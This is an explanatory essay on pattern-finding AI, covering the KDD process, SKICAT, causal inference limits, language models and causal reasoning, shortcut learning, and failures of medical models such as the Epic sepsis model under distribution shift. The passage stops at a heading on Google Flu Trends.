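# Pattern-finding AI and the human work of interpretation and transfer

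## What do pattern-finding systems deliver, and what is left to people?

Data mining means running algorithms over a dataset to find patterns that nobody specified in advance. A pattern is any regularity in the data, such as two quantities that rise and fall together, a cluster of similar customers, or a rule that predicts which borrowers will default. Retailers, banks and observatories were all mining their records by the mid-1990s, and for a long time they divided the work in much the same way. Software found the patterns, and a person worked out what each one meant, how it fitted with what researchers already knew, and whether it would hold elsewhere. Computers have since taken over some of the human work, but people disagree about how much, and about what it would take to hand over the rest.

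Most mining programs use machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. These examples are called training data, and for a spam filter they are emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A spam filter is also narrow AI, a system that does one task or handles one kind of data.

Many different rules can fit the same examples, so every learning system has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some kinds of rule over others. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. The usual kind tests one measurement at a time, such as whether a person's income is above a certain figure. It therefore divides the data into boxes, and it needs many small boxes to approximate a curved boundary.

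Developers later built foundation models, which they train on broad data, such as text from across the web, and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, writing code, using tools and reading the results. It might analyse a spreadsheet, for instance, and rerun the analysis after an error. The trained model inside the agent is called the base model, and the software around it, which supplies prompts, tools and memory, is called the scaffold. Scaling means improving a system by adding data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or computation without changing its basic design. Training the same network on ten times as much text is one example. Adding a new kind of memory doesn't count as scaling because it changes the design.

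### Mining as one step of nine

In *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, a 1996 conference paper, Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth used "data mining" to mean a single step in a longer process, knowledge discovery in databases. They defined this process as the non-trivial identification of "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data". A valid pattern holds on new data with some degree of certainty, a novel one is new at least to the system, a useful one brings the user some benefit, and an understandable one makes sense to a person, if necessary after further processing. "Non-trivial" rules out simple calculations such as taking an average. They thought that validity and usefulness could often be measured, but that novelty and understandability were much more subjective.

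Their process has nine steps:

1. Learn about the field and what people already know in it, and fix the goal.
2. Choose the dataset, or the variables and samples to search.
3. Clean the data, which includes deciding what to do about noise and missing values.
4. Find features that represent the data well, and reduce the number of variables.
5. Match the goal to a type of method, such as classification (putting cases into known classes), regression (predicting a number) or clustering (grouping similar cases).
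6. Choose the algorithm and the models it will search through.
7. Mine the data for patterns.
8. Interpret the patterns, going back to any earlier step if necessary.
9. Consolidate the knowledge: report it or build it into another system, and resolve any conflicts with earlier beliefs.

The user makes many of the decisions, and the process can loop between any two steps. Most earlier research had focused on step seven, although the other steps mattered as much in practice.

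Fayyad and colleagues also warned against running step seven blindly, a practice statisticians deride as data dredging. If a program tests a million candidate models on purely random data at a significance level of 0.001, about a thousand will pass. Statistical corrections can remove most of these false positives, but they don't explain the patterns that survive.

### A sky survey as a worked example

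One example is SKICAT, the Sky Image Cataloging and Analysis Tool, which *Scientific Data Mining in Astronomy* (2009) describes as the standard example of astronomical data mining in conference talks. Fayyad, Djorgovski and Weir built it to process a photographic survey of the northern sky from Palomar Observatory in California (*From Digitized Images to Online Catalogs Data Mining a Sky Survey*, 1996). The scanned plates came to about three terabytes and showed some two billion objects, far too many to go through by eye. SKICAT classified each object as a star, a star with fuzz, a galaxy or an artefact (a flaw in the image).

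Before the program could learn anything, people chose the four classes and the measurements. Existing software recorded 40 quantities for each object, such as its brightness and area, but many of these varied from plate to plate with the night and the sky conditions. The team therefore devised extra measurements that varied less. Two of them compared each object with the blur that the atmosphere gives to a single point of light. When the team left these two out, the error rate of one tree-learning program rose from about 9% to more than 20%.

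An astronomer can't reliably classify most of the faint objects from the plates, so the team took labels from sharper images of a few small regions, made by a separate telescope with an electronic camera. Weir labelled 1,688 objects in these images by hand. The learning program then searched for rules that linked his labels to the measurements from the poorer plates. The team trained it on three plates, tested it on a fourth, and repeated this with each plate in turn. Accuracy averaged 94.2%, against 75.6% for a basic decision-tree program. SKICAT could now classify objects too faint for people to classify from the same images, which tripled the number of classified objects compared with the best earlier photographic surveys.

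So even in the 1990s, a narrow system could beat people at the mining step, given the right preparation. The output was an enormous table with a label in every row. Turning that table into astronomical knowledge took interpretation, integration and transfer, which are different enough that a system could be good at one and poor at another.

### Interpretation

Interpretation means saying what a pattern shows about the world, including what caused it. The Palomar astronomers had to do this when they tried AutoClass, a clustering program that received no labels and divided a sample of objects into four groups. In *Data-Mining a Large Digital Sky Survey*, Djorgovski, de Carvalho and colleagues report that they identified the groups, "with an astronomical hindsight", as stars, stars with fuzz, and two types of galaxy. They checked the objects' colours, which they had withheld from the program,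 and found that the two galaxy groups differed in colour as well. That is good evidence that AutoClass had found a real division, but the astronomers were the ones who recognised the galaxies and thought of using colour as an independent check.

The fuzzy stars were harder to interpret. Early follow-up suggested that many were previously unrecognised active galaxies, which have unusually bright centres. But the group might also have included scanning faults or chance overlaps between a star and a faint galaxy. Different causes can leave the same pattern in a dataset, so choosing between them takes context, meaning the knowledge beyond the data needed to read the pattern correctly. Here the context included how telescopes blur light and how often the classifier went wrong. *The Palomar Digital Sky Survey (DPOSS)* states that astronomers need to know how accurate the classifier's labels are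 before they draw conclusions from a catalogue of supposed stars or galaxies.

To automate interpretation, a system would have to propose what the objects in an unnamed group are and identify the rival explanations and the observations that would distinguish between them. Its answers would usually have to be right, and a fluent description of the group would not be enough.

### Integration

Integration means combining a finding with other findings and with existing knowledge. Astronomers did this when they searched for very distant quasars, the bright cores of galaxies. On a photographic plate a quasar looks just like a star, and only about one star-like object in a million is a quasar of this distant kind, so these quasars could not be identified from SKICAT's labels alone. But the astronomers knew that hydrogen absorbs part of the light from such distant objects, which makes them look very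 red through one pair of filters and blue through another. They used the labels and colours together to choose candidates, then checked each one by splitting its light into a spectrum. The reliable star labels helped a great deal because they excluded red galaxies, the main source of false candidates. Djorgovski and colleagues had found about 30 new quasars by the time they wrote.

Integration also includes noticing when results conflict. In *Cataloging of the Digitized POSS-II, and Some Initial Scientific Results From It*, Djorgovski, de Carvalho and colleagues compared the clustering of galaxies in their catalogue with that in an earlier survey of the southern sky and found less clustering on large scales. They suspected that the southern team's brightness calibration varied between fields and that its software had confused some stars with galaxies. In step nine of the 1996 process, people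 are meant to resolve conflicts like this. To automate that work, a system would have to find the southern survey without a prompt, notice the disagreement, and trace it to a cause that held up when someone checked.

### Transfer

Transfer means applying what one has learned in one setting or field to another. The 1996 list has no separate step for it, although the definition requires patterns to hold on new data. The usual obstacle is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A mild form of this occurred whenever SKICAT was used on a plate from a different night, but it still worked because the team had designed measurements that stayed reliable from plate to plate.

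Larger moves took more work. *The Second-Generation Guide Star Catalog* (2008) describes a project to find stars that telescopes could steer by, which also used scanned survey plates, including the Palomar ones. The team wrote its own software, assembled a new training set of 5,334 hand-classified objects and grew new decision trees. It also changed the inductive bias, choosing trees that could test a weighted combination of measurements instead of one measurement at a time. People carried the general method from one project to the other, but not SKICAT's rules. This doesn't prove that the rules would have failed for this task, since the team had its own aims and may have had other reasons to start afresh.

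The same was true between fields. Fayyad and colleagues wanted to catalogue about a million small volcanoes in radar images of Venus, but they had no ready-made set of good measurements like the one astronomers had supplied for SKICAT. A separate tool had to learn from examples that users marked in the images. With automated transfer, a system could work out which of its rules still applied to a new survey or planet and adapt the others, without new human labelling or design. It would also have to recognise when none of its rules could be reused.

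### Why the old observation needs checking again

In *KDD for science data analysis* (1996), Fayyad, Haussler and Stolorz proposed that software should spare scientists from dealing with the size of their datasets so that they could concentrate on creative analysis, forming hypotheses and drawing insights. They argued that machines "do not even remotely approach humans" at those tasks.

That was a fair description of SKICAT. It applies much less clearly to current systems, because they are no longer narrow in the 1996 sense. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, observes that the machine-learning systems that spread through research from the 1990s rarely worked beyond the problems people had designed them for. He contrasts them with agents that read literature, generate hypotheses, design experiments and criticise one another's proposals. In his account, the scientist's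 part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. He also lists persistent weaknesses, including invented facts and limited robustness.

In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) gave Google's general-purpose model Gemini a task much like SKICAT's: telling real changes in the sky from image flaws, in data from three telescopes. Astronomers wrote short instructions and supplied 15 annotated examples per telescope, whereas SKICAT's makers had needed 1,688 labels. Accuracy averaged 93%. Specialised neural networks commonly exceed 98% on such tasks, but Gemini moved between telescopes with very little help and explained every decision in words. Twelve astronomers rated 200 of the explanations, giving an average score above 4 out of 5. They judged how well the words matched what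 was visible in the images, so the result is stronger evidence about description than about interpretation. The study used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

Newer systems are also built for the later steps of the process. *AstroGenesis* (2026) presents a team of agents that retrieves papers, fetches observations at many wavelengths, fits physical models and suggests research directions. *MAASAI* (2026) surveys similar systems in other branches of astronomy, along with a general one, The AI Scientist, that goes from an idea through experiments to a finished manuscript. *ASTRA* (2026) states that fully autonomous research systems now exist. Its own system still supplements the base model with a scaffold that runs a fixed set of physics checks every time, such as whether the units match and whether energy is conserved, and no agent's interpretation can override them.

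In principle, software now does interpretation and integration as well as mining, and it makes some kinds of transfer much easier. But a component that generates hypotheses may still generate bad ones, so testing the 1996 observation requires measuring how often these systems do each job correctly.

There are two main proposals for addressing these systems' shortcomings. One is to keep scaling. Much of the context that AutoClass lacked is in textbooks and papers, and a larger model trained on more of them may learn enough of it to do the remaining work. The other is to build a different kind of system, perhaps one based on a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that produce the data. If scaling is enough, mistakes in interpretation, integration and transfer should keep falling as base models grow, even when the design stays the same. Otherwise, some should persist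 until the design changes.

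## Why does a pattern in data not say what it means?

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, they gave a patient who had died a higher risk than one who had survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score. But the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Another program, less accurate but with rules that people could read, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

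The rule was true of the patients in the data. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk abstract, Caruana recalls that the doctors on the project, when asked about it, called asthma a serious risk factor and thought hospitals had probably admitted most patients with asthma at once. Many had gone straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions could have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

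Some invented numbers show why the program couldn't have worked this out from its data. Suppose a hospital puts every pneumonia patient with asthma in intensive care and gives everyone else ordinary care:

| Patients | Number | Care | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 100 | Intensive | 5 | 5% |
| Without asthma | 900 | Ordinary | 90 | 10% |

Suppose also that 20 of the 100 asthma patients would have died with ordinary care. Intensive care then saved 15 lives, and the hospital would lose them if it trusted the rule and withdrew that care. But the table would look the same if asthma protected people, so that five of the 100 would die with either kind of care. The table can't distinguish these cases because no asthma patient in it received ordinary care. Adding a million patients from hospitals with the same admission policy would make the 5% more precise, but it still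 wouldn't show how many asthma patients would die with ordinary care.

The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing that variable, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns like it the networks had learned. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project, the asthma pattern came back, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of the patients, because zero meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. An analyst has to know how people filled in that column to read it correctly.

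### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels. The lowest is association, such as the fact that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The middle level is intervention, which includes questions such as what would happen to sales if the shop doubled the price. The highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The asthma rule describes an association, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know the effect of an intervention.

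*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the levels using a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a function for each variable that sets its value from its causes, and probabilities for background factors outside the model. An intervention replaces one of the functions with a fixed value. P(Y | X = 1) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to be 1, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the probability of Y if someone had set X to 1 in every case.

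These two probabilities can support opposite conclusions. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. High blood pressure occurs in 95% of the resistant patients and none of the others. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

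In the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't. Yet only 25% would survive if officials gave it to everyone, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. The drug looks good in the records because the doctors mostly gave it to people it helped. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived had they taken the drug. This counterfactual figure comes from knowing the whole model. No experiment could measure it directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patients.

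### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the facts at one level almost never determine all the facts at the level above. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because for every model there is another that produces the same observational data but implies a different answer to some question about an intervention.

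The proof works by building the second model. If some of the variables depend on one another, the second model can make them all depend on a single hidden factor instead and still produce the same data. If none of them do, it can add a dependence that the data don't reveal. In one example, half of all patients recover whether or not they took a treatment. These data fit the obvious reading, that the treatment does nothing, but they also fit a model in which treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%. So even the absence of a pattern can be interpreted in more than one way, and more data of the same kind or a faster computer won't settle which interpretation is right.

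The theorem isn't specifically about machines. A doctor who had only the asthma table, and knew nothing about hospitals, would be stuck as well.

Causal conclusions are still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. In the drug example, suppose an analyst knows that blood pressure was the only thing about the patients that influenced the prescriptions. The analyst can then compare survival with and without the drug separately for patients with and without high blood pressure. Among patients with high blood pressure, 100% survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the others, the figures are about 1.6% and 31%. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of the population, so the expected survival rate if everyone takes the drug is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or about 25%. The same calculation for no drug gives 40%. Both answers are correct and come from the original records plus one assumption.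 If something unrecorded had also influenced the doctors, the calculation would have given a wrong answer, and the analyst could not have detected the error from the records.

Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as a procedure with three inputs: a question, a model that encodes assumptions, and data. The output includes whether the assumptions and data are enough to answer the question. The assumptions can sometimes be mild. For example, some methods recover parts of the causal structure from observational data by assuming, roughly, that causal influences don't cancel out exactly. A machine may also be able to run experiments or look up the results of other people's experiments. The theorem doesn't rule out any of these approaches.

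### Patterns that arise by chance

The asthma rule described something real, but data dredging also turns up patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. Suppose a program tests 10,000 genes for a link with some disease. For each gene it calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no link. At the common threshold of 0.05, about 500 genes will pass even if none of them is linked to the disease.

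Most of the findings can still be false when a few of the links are real. Suppose 100 of the genes matter and the tests detect 80 of them. Tests on the other 9,900 will produce about 495 false findings, so only about 14% of the genes on the program's list matter.

A standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a gene would need a p-value below 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005. With that threshold, the expected number of false findings across all the tests is at most 0.05, so the chance of even one is no more than 5%. Many real but weak links will also fail the stricter test. The analyst also has to know how many tests there were. If a team publishes one striking result and doesn't mention the other 9,999 tests, a reader can't make the correction from the data alone.

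### Can enough data replace theory?

Some people have thought that having enough data would remove these worries. In *The End of Theory*, an essay in *Wired*, Anderson (2008) argued that companies such as Google no longer had to settle for models of the world. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote. The blog post *Wired drinks the Science 2.0 kool-aid* (2008) quoted that line and called the idea mostly bunk.

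Anderson had a point about prediction. A chemistry blog post, also titled *The End of Theory* (2008), gives an example from nuclear magnetic resonance. In this technique, each carbon atom in a molecule produces a signal whose position depends on the atoms around it. Chemists can predict the position by looking up carbon atoms with similar surroundings in a database, without needing a theory of the signal each time. Even the asthma rule would have been useful for forecasting deaths at a hospital that wasn't going to change its admission policy. Prediction is enough when nobody plans to act on the supposed cause and conditions stay the same, but models often fail when they are used at a new hospital.

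The physicist Sean Carroll replied in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008) with an example from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The collider would produce far more data than anyone could store, so a system called the trigger would have to select very quickly which events to keep. Physicists would therefore need some idea of what was worth keeping before they had a dataset to mine.

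The later causal hierarchy theorem is a more general reply because it holds for any amount of observational data. Internet companies get around this limit by also running A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. These tests are interventions, so a company that uses them to learn what its users will do isn't relying on the volume of its data alone.

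### Do language models learn causes from text?

Language models make the theorem harder to apply because the text they learn from describes experiments and explains why things happen, even though learning to predict the next word looks like pure association. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call this a possible "loop hole" in the theorem, since the causal assumptions the theorem requires may be in the training data. A program could learn that higher altitude causes lower temperature by analysing measurements from many mountains, or by reading it in Wikipedia. The researchers conjecture that language models only recite causal facts of this kind, and pick up false statements along with true ones.

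In an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Pearl agreed that the restrictions no longer held when the data were text, but not that the models understood causes. After some prompting, ChatGPT had even answered his puzzle about a firing squad, in which a prisoner still dies if one of two soldiers refrains from shooting, because either shot is enough to kill him. But Pearl thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that a user would have to start from scratch on a similarly structured problem about inoculations.

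There is good evidence that models often repeat material from their training data. A common test asks a model to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) found that models such as GPT-4 had memorised some of the standard graphs. Given only the name and variables of a graph called Asia, a model reproduced every arrow. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 on Asia to 0.54 on a graph about Alzheimer's disease that experts had published after the model's training data ended. Combining the model's suggestions with a statistical analysis of data raised accuracy to 0.67. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph had disagreed a good deal.

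Sceptics think this dependence comes from the training method. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that next-word prediction teaches models common ways of expressing causal knowledge, and that they perform poorly on unfamiliar material. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) objects that a model links the words "push" and "fall" without any experience of pushing things, but concedes that such associations are often enough to imitate human causal reasoning.

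On the other side, *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues that models must infer general relationships from text, because they produce meaningful sequences of words that appear nowhere in their training data. This is weak evidence on its own, since a new sentence can restate a fact from the training data. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) test the idea more directly in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They invented a simple language to describe 59,049 causal systems, each with four variables, and trained a GPT-style network to predict the next symbol. For most systems, the training text included both noisy results of interventions and answers to counterfactual questions, but for 1,000 systems it included only the results.

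The network nevertheless answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a simple guess. It can't have memorised these answers because it had never seen them. When the researchers altered the network's internal record of one causal link, its answers changed as expected for the altered system. This is strong evidence that next-word prediction can produce causal reasoning, though the systems were tiny and all of one mathematical type. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the text described interventions.

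The most informative results on current commercial models come from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026). *CausalDS* generated new stories and datasets from hidden causal models, so no agent could have memorised the answers. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, while unmeasured soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. All twelve agents recovered the causal structure from the stories almost without error. Changing the names and setting but not the structure made little difference, which suggests that Pearl's remark about the firing squad and inoculations is out of date.

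The agents were much less reliable at recognising when the data couldn't answer a question. Some that got nearly every answerable question right still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The typical mistake was to treat something like the subsidy as a way of measuring the effect of irrigation. Economists do use subsidies this way, but they need assumptions that the stories didn't supply. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 96% on the right-or-wrong tasks in an exam modelled on real datasets and 90% on those in a harder exam. The weakest model scored 59% and 47%.

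So the claim that language models can only repeat causal statements no longer holds, although much of their output about any particular field may still be repetition. Repetition can be enough for interpreting data. A model that had only memorised that doctors rush asthma patients into intensive care could have explained the pneumonia rule.

### Where the missing context can come from

In the pneumonia project, the context came from doctors, who knew how hospitals treated asthma and suspected what had gone wrong as soon as they saw the rule. But somebody had to show them the rule, and their explanation, though probable, was untested.

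A hospital could have tested whether intensive care helped by randomly assigning patients to intensive or ordinary care. Asthma would then no longer determine the treatment, and the death rates would show the effect of each kind of care. But the experiment would be unethical, as Caruana points out in his slides, because some asthma patients would go without care that doctors believed they needed.

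Where experiments are cheap and harmless, a machine could run them itself, but it has to choose the right ones. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. An agent had 15 experiments to work out which of about 25 controls to change. The researchers assigned the causes at random so that book knowledge would be of little help. GPT-6 Astra found a good repair and explained the causes adequately in 43% of cases, the best result of the twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed less than 4%, even though it was among the best at answering causal questions when the researchers told it what to find out. Agents that tested a working repair almost always recommended it, so their main difficulty was deciding what to try. No model did well when a system had two independent causes of failure, and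 GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in only 6% of those cases.

Text is the easiest source to obtain, and a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of it. Medical books explain why asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, but they are much less likely to mention that one set of hospital records used zero to mean a normal heart rate. Unless the dataset came with notes, a system would have to ask the people who compiled it, or notice that no heart rates between 40 and 120 were recorded and work out why.

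## Why do models fail in new settings, and does training on many fields help?

A hospital can forecast deaths without knowing what causes them, but it needs the forecasts to be accurate for its own patients. The usual test can't show that they will be. Developers set aside a random part of their dataset, called held-out data, then train a model on the rest and score it on the held-out data. A random split makes the two parts alike in almost every way, so a good score shows only that the model works on more data of the same kind.

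The right test depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of models for tables, describes two analysts with the same transaction records. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions. She can split the records at random into training and test sets, because the cases she will check come from the same pool as her training data. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random split would make his model look better than it is, because the model could learn from transactions that happened after the ones it was tested on.

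### What can change between settings

Different forms of distribution shift cause different problems. The mix of cases can change, as when a new hospital treats more people over 80. A model may have seen too few such patients to learn much about them. The outcome can also become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. The predicted risks may then all be too low or too high, even if the model still ranks the patients correctly.

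A change in the relation between the measurements and the outcome does the most harm. For example, the asthma rule would become false at a hospital that stopped sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing on pictures where position did not indicate the shape.

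At least three rules fitted the training pictures. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favoured the shape rule, although it is the one people expect. The network's inductive bias determined which rule it learned. It was fully connected, meaning every pixel had its own connections, so it could easily learn where things were. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over a picture, would have ruled out the shortcut.

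Other shortcuts are harder to prevent. Photographs of cows usually show grass, so a network can learn to recognise the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that opportunities for such shortcuts remain even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. If 99% of the cows in a collection stand on grass, a collection a hundred times larger from the same sources will have about the same proportion. More varied photographs would help, but the people choosing them have to know what to vary.

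Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which surprised the researchers because rats see colour poorly.

### Underspecification

A second problem remains even when a model could learn a good rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. These models can behave very differently in use, though developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

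In a simple version of the cow problem, a program gives each photograph a score of a × shape + b × grass, where "shape" is 1 if the animal is shaped like a cow, "grass" is 1 if it stands on grass, and each is 0 otherwise. The program answers "cow" if the score is above 0.5. If every cow in the data stands on grass and every other animal stands on sand, any positive a and b that add up to 1 will classify all the photographs correctly. But a cow on a beach scores only a, so a program with a = 0.9 recognises it and one with a = 0.1 doesn't. Both programs classify held-out photographs from the same data correctly, so testing on those photographs can't distinguish them, and which one the developer gets may depend on the random numbers at the start of training.

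D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. They then stress-tested the models under conditions that matter in use, such as blurred images or a different group of patients. In every application, models with near-equal scores on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests.

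Underspecification differs from cases where a shortcut improves the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer network that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so any network trained to be as accurate as possible on those images would use them, and retraining would not help. When a procedure is underspecified, however, some of the models it could return may be sound. A developer who thinks of the right stress test and runs it can choose one of them, often without losing ordinary accuracy.

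### An X-ray model that recognised hospitals

For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and measured the results by AUC, the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which a model gives the sick patient the higher risk. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

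A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which supplied none of the training data. The combined score was odd, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images. In the combined test, nearly three quarters of the pairs therefore matched a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and always rated Mount Sinai patients as higher risk would get all these pairs right, along with about half of the same-hospital pairs by luck. Zech and colleagues tried this rule, and it scored 0.861.

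The networks could certainly have used the hospital system an image came from. A separate network, trained to identify the system, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital system without the token.

To find out whether networks would exploit such clues, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but its distribution between the hospitals varied:

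| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on, but in Indiana the networks trained on the four unbalanced sets all scored lower than the one trained on the balanced set. This is strong evidence that the networks used the shortcut, because the researchers changed the rates deliberately. The Indiana scores are imprecise, though, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also found that networks trained on images from a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, so networks don't always fail in a new hospital.

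A model's performance can also drop within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one institution. It scored 0.76 on the first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, mostly from a longer and later period.

### The Epic sepsis model

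Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a medical-records software company, released a model to warn hospitals about patients at risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

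Much of this gap came from a disagreement about what to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded warnings that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was of little use to hospitals. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, a problem similar to the ink marks around the skin lesions.

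Other hospitals had similar trouble. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025. Each health system can retrain the new version on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients.

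That is a clear improvement, but people still had to adapt the model to each site. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set the alarm at 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another at 37. Staff would also have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. All four systems had retrained the model first, so the study can't show how well it would have worked at new sites without retraining.

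A sepsis model's score also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one set of predictions from a locally trained copy of the new version against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore publish quite different scores for a model that worked equally well at both.

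### Google Flu Trends

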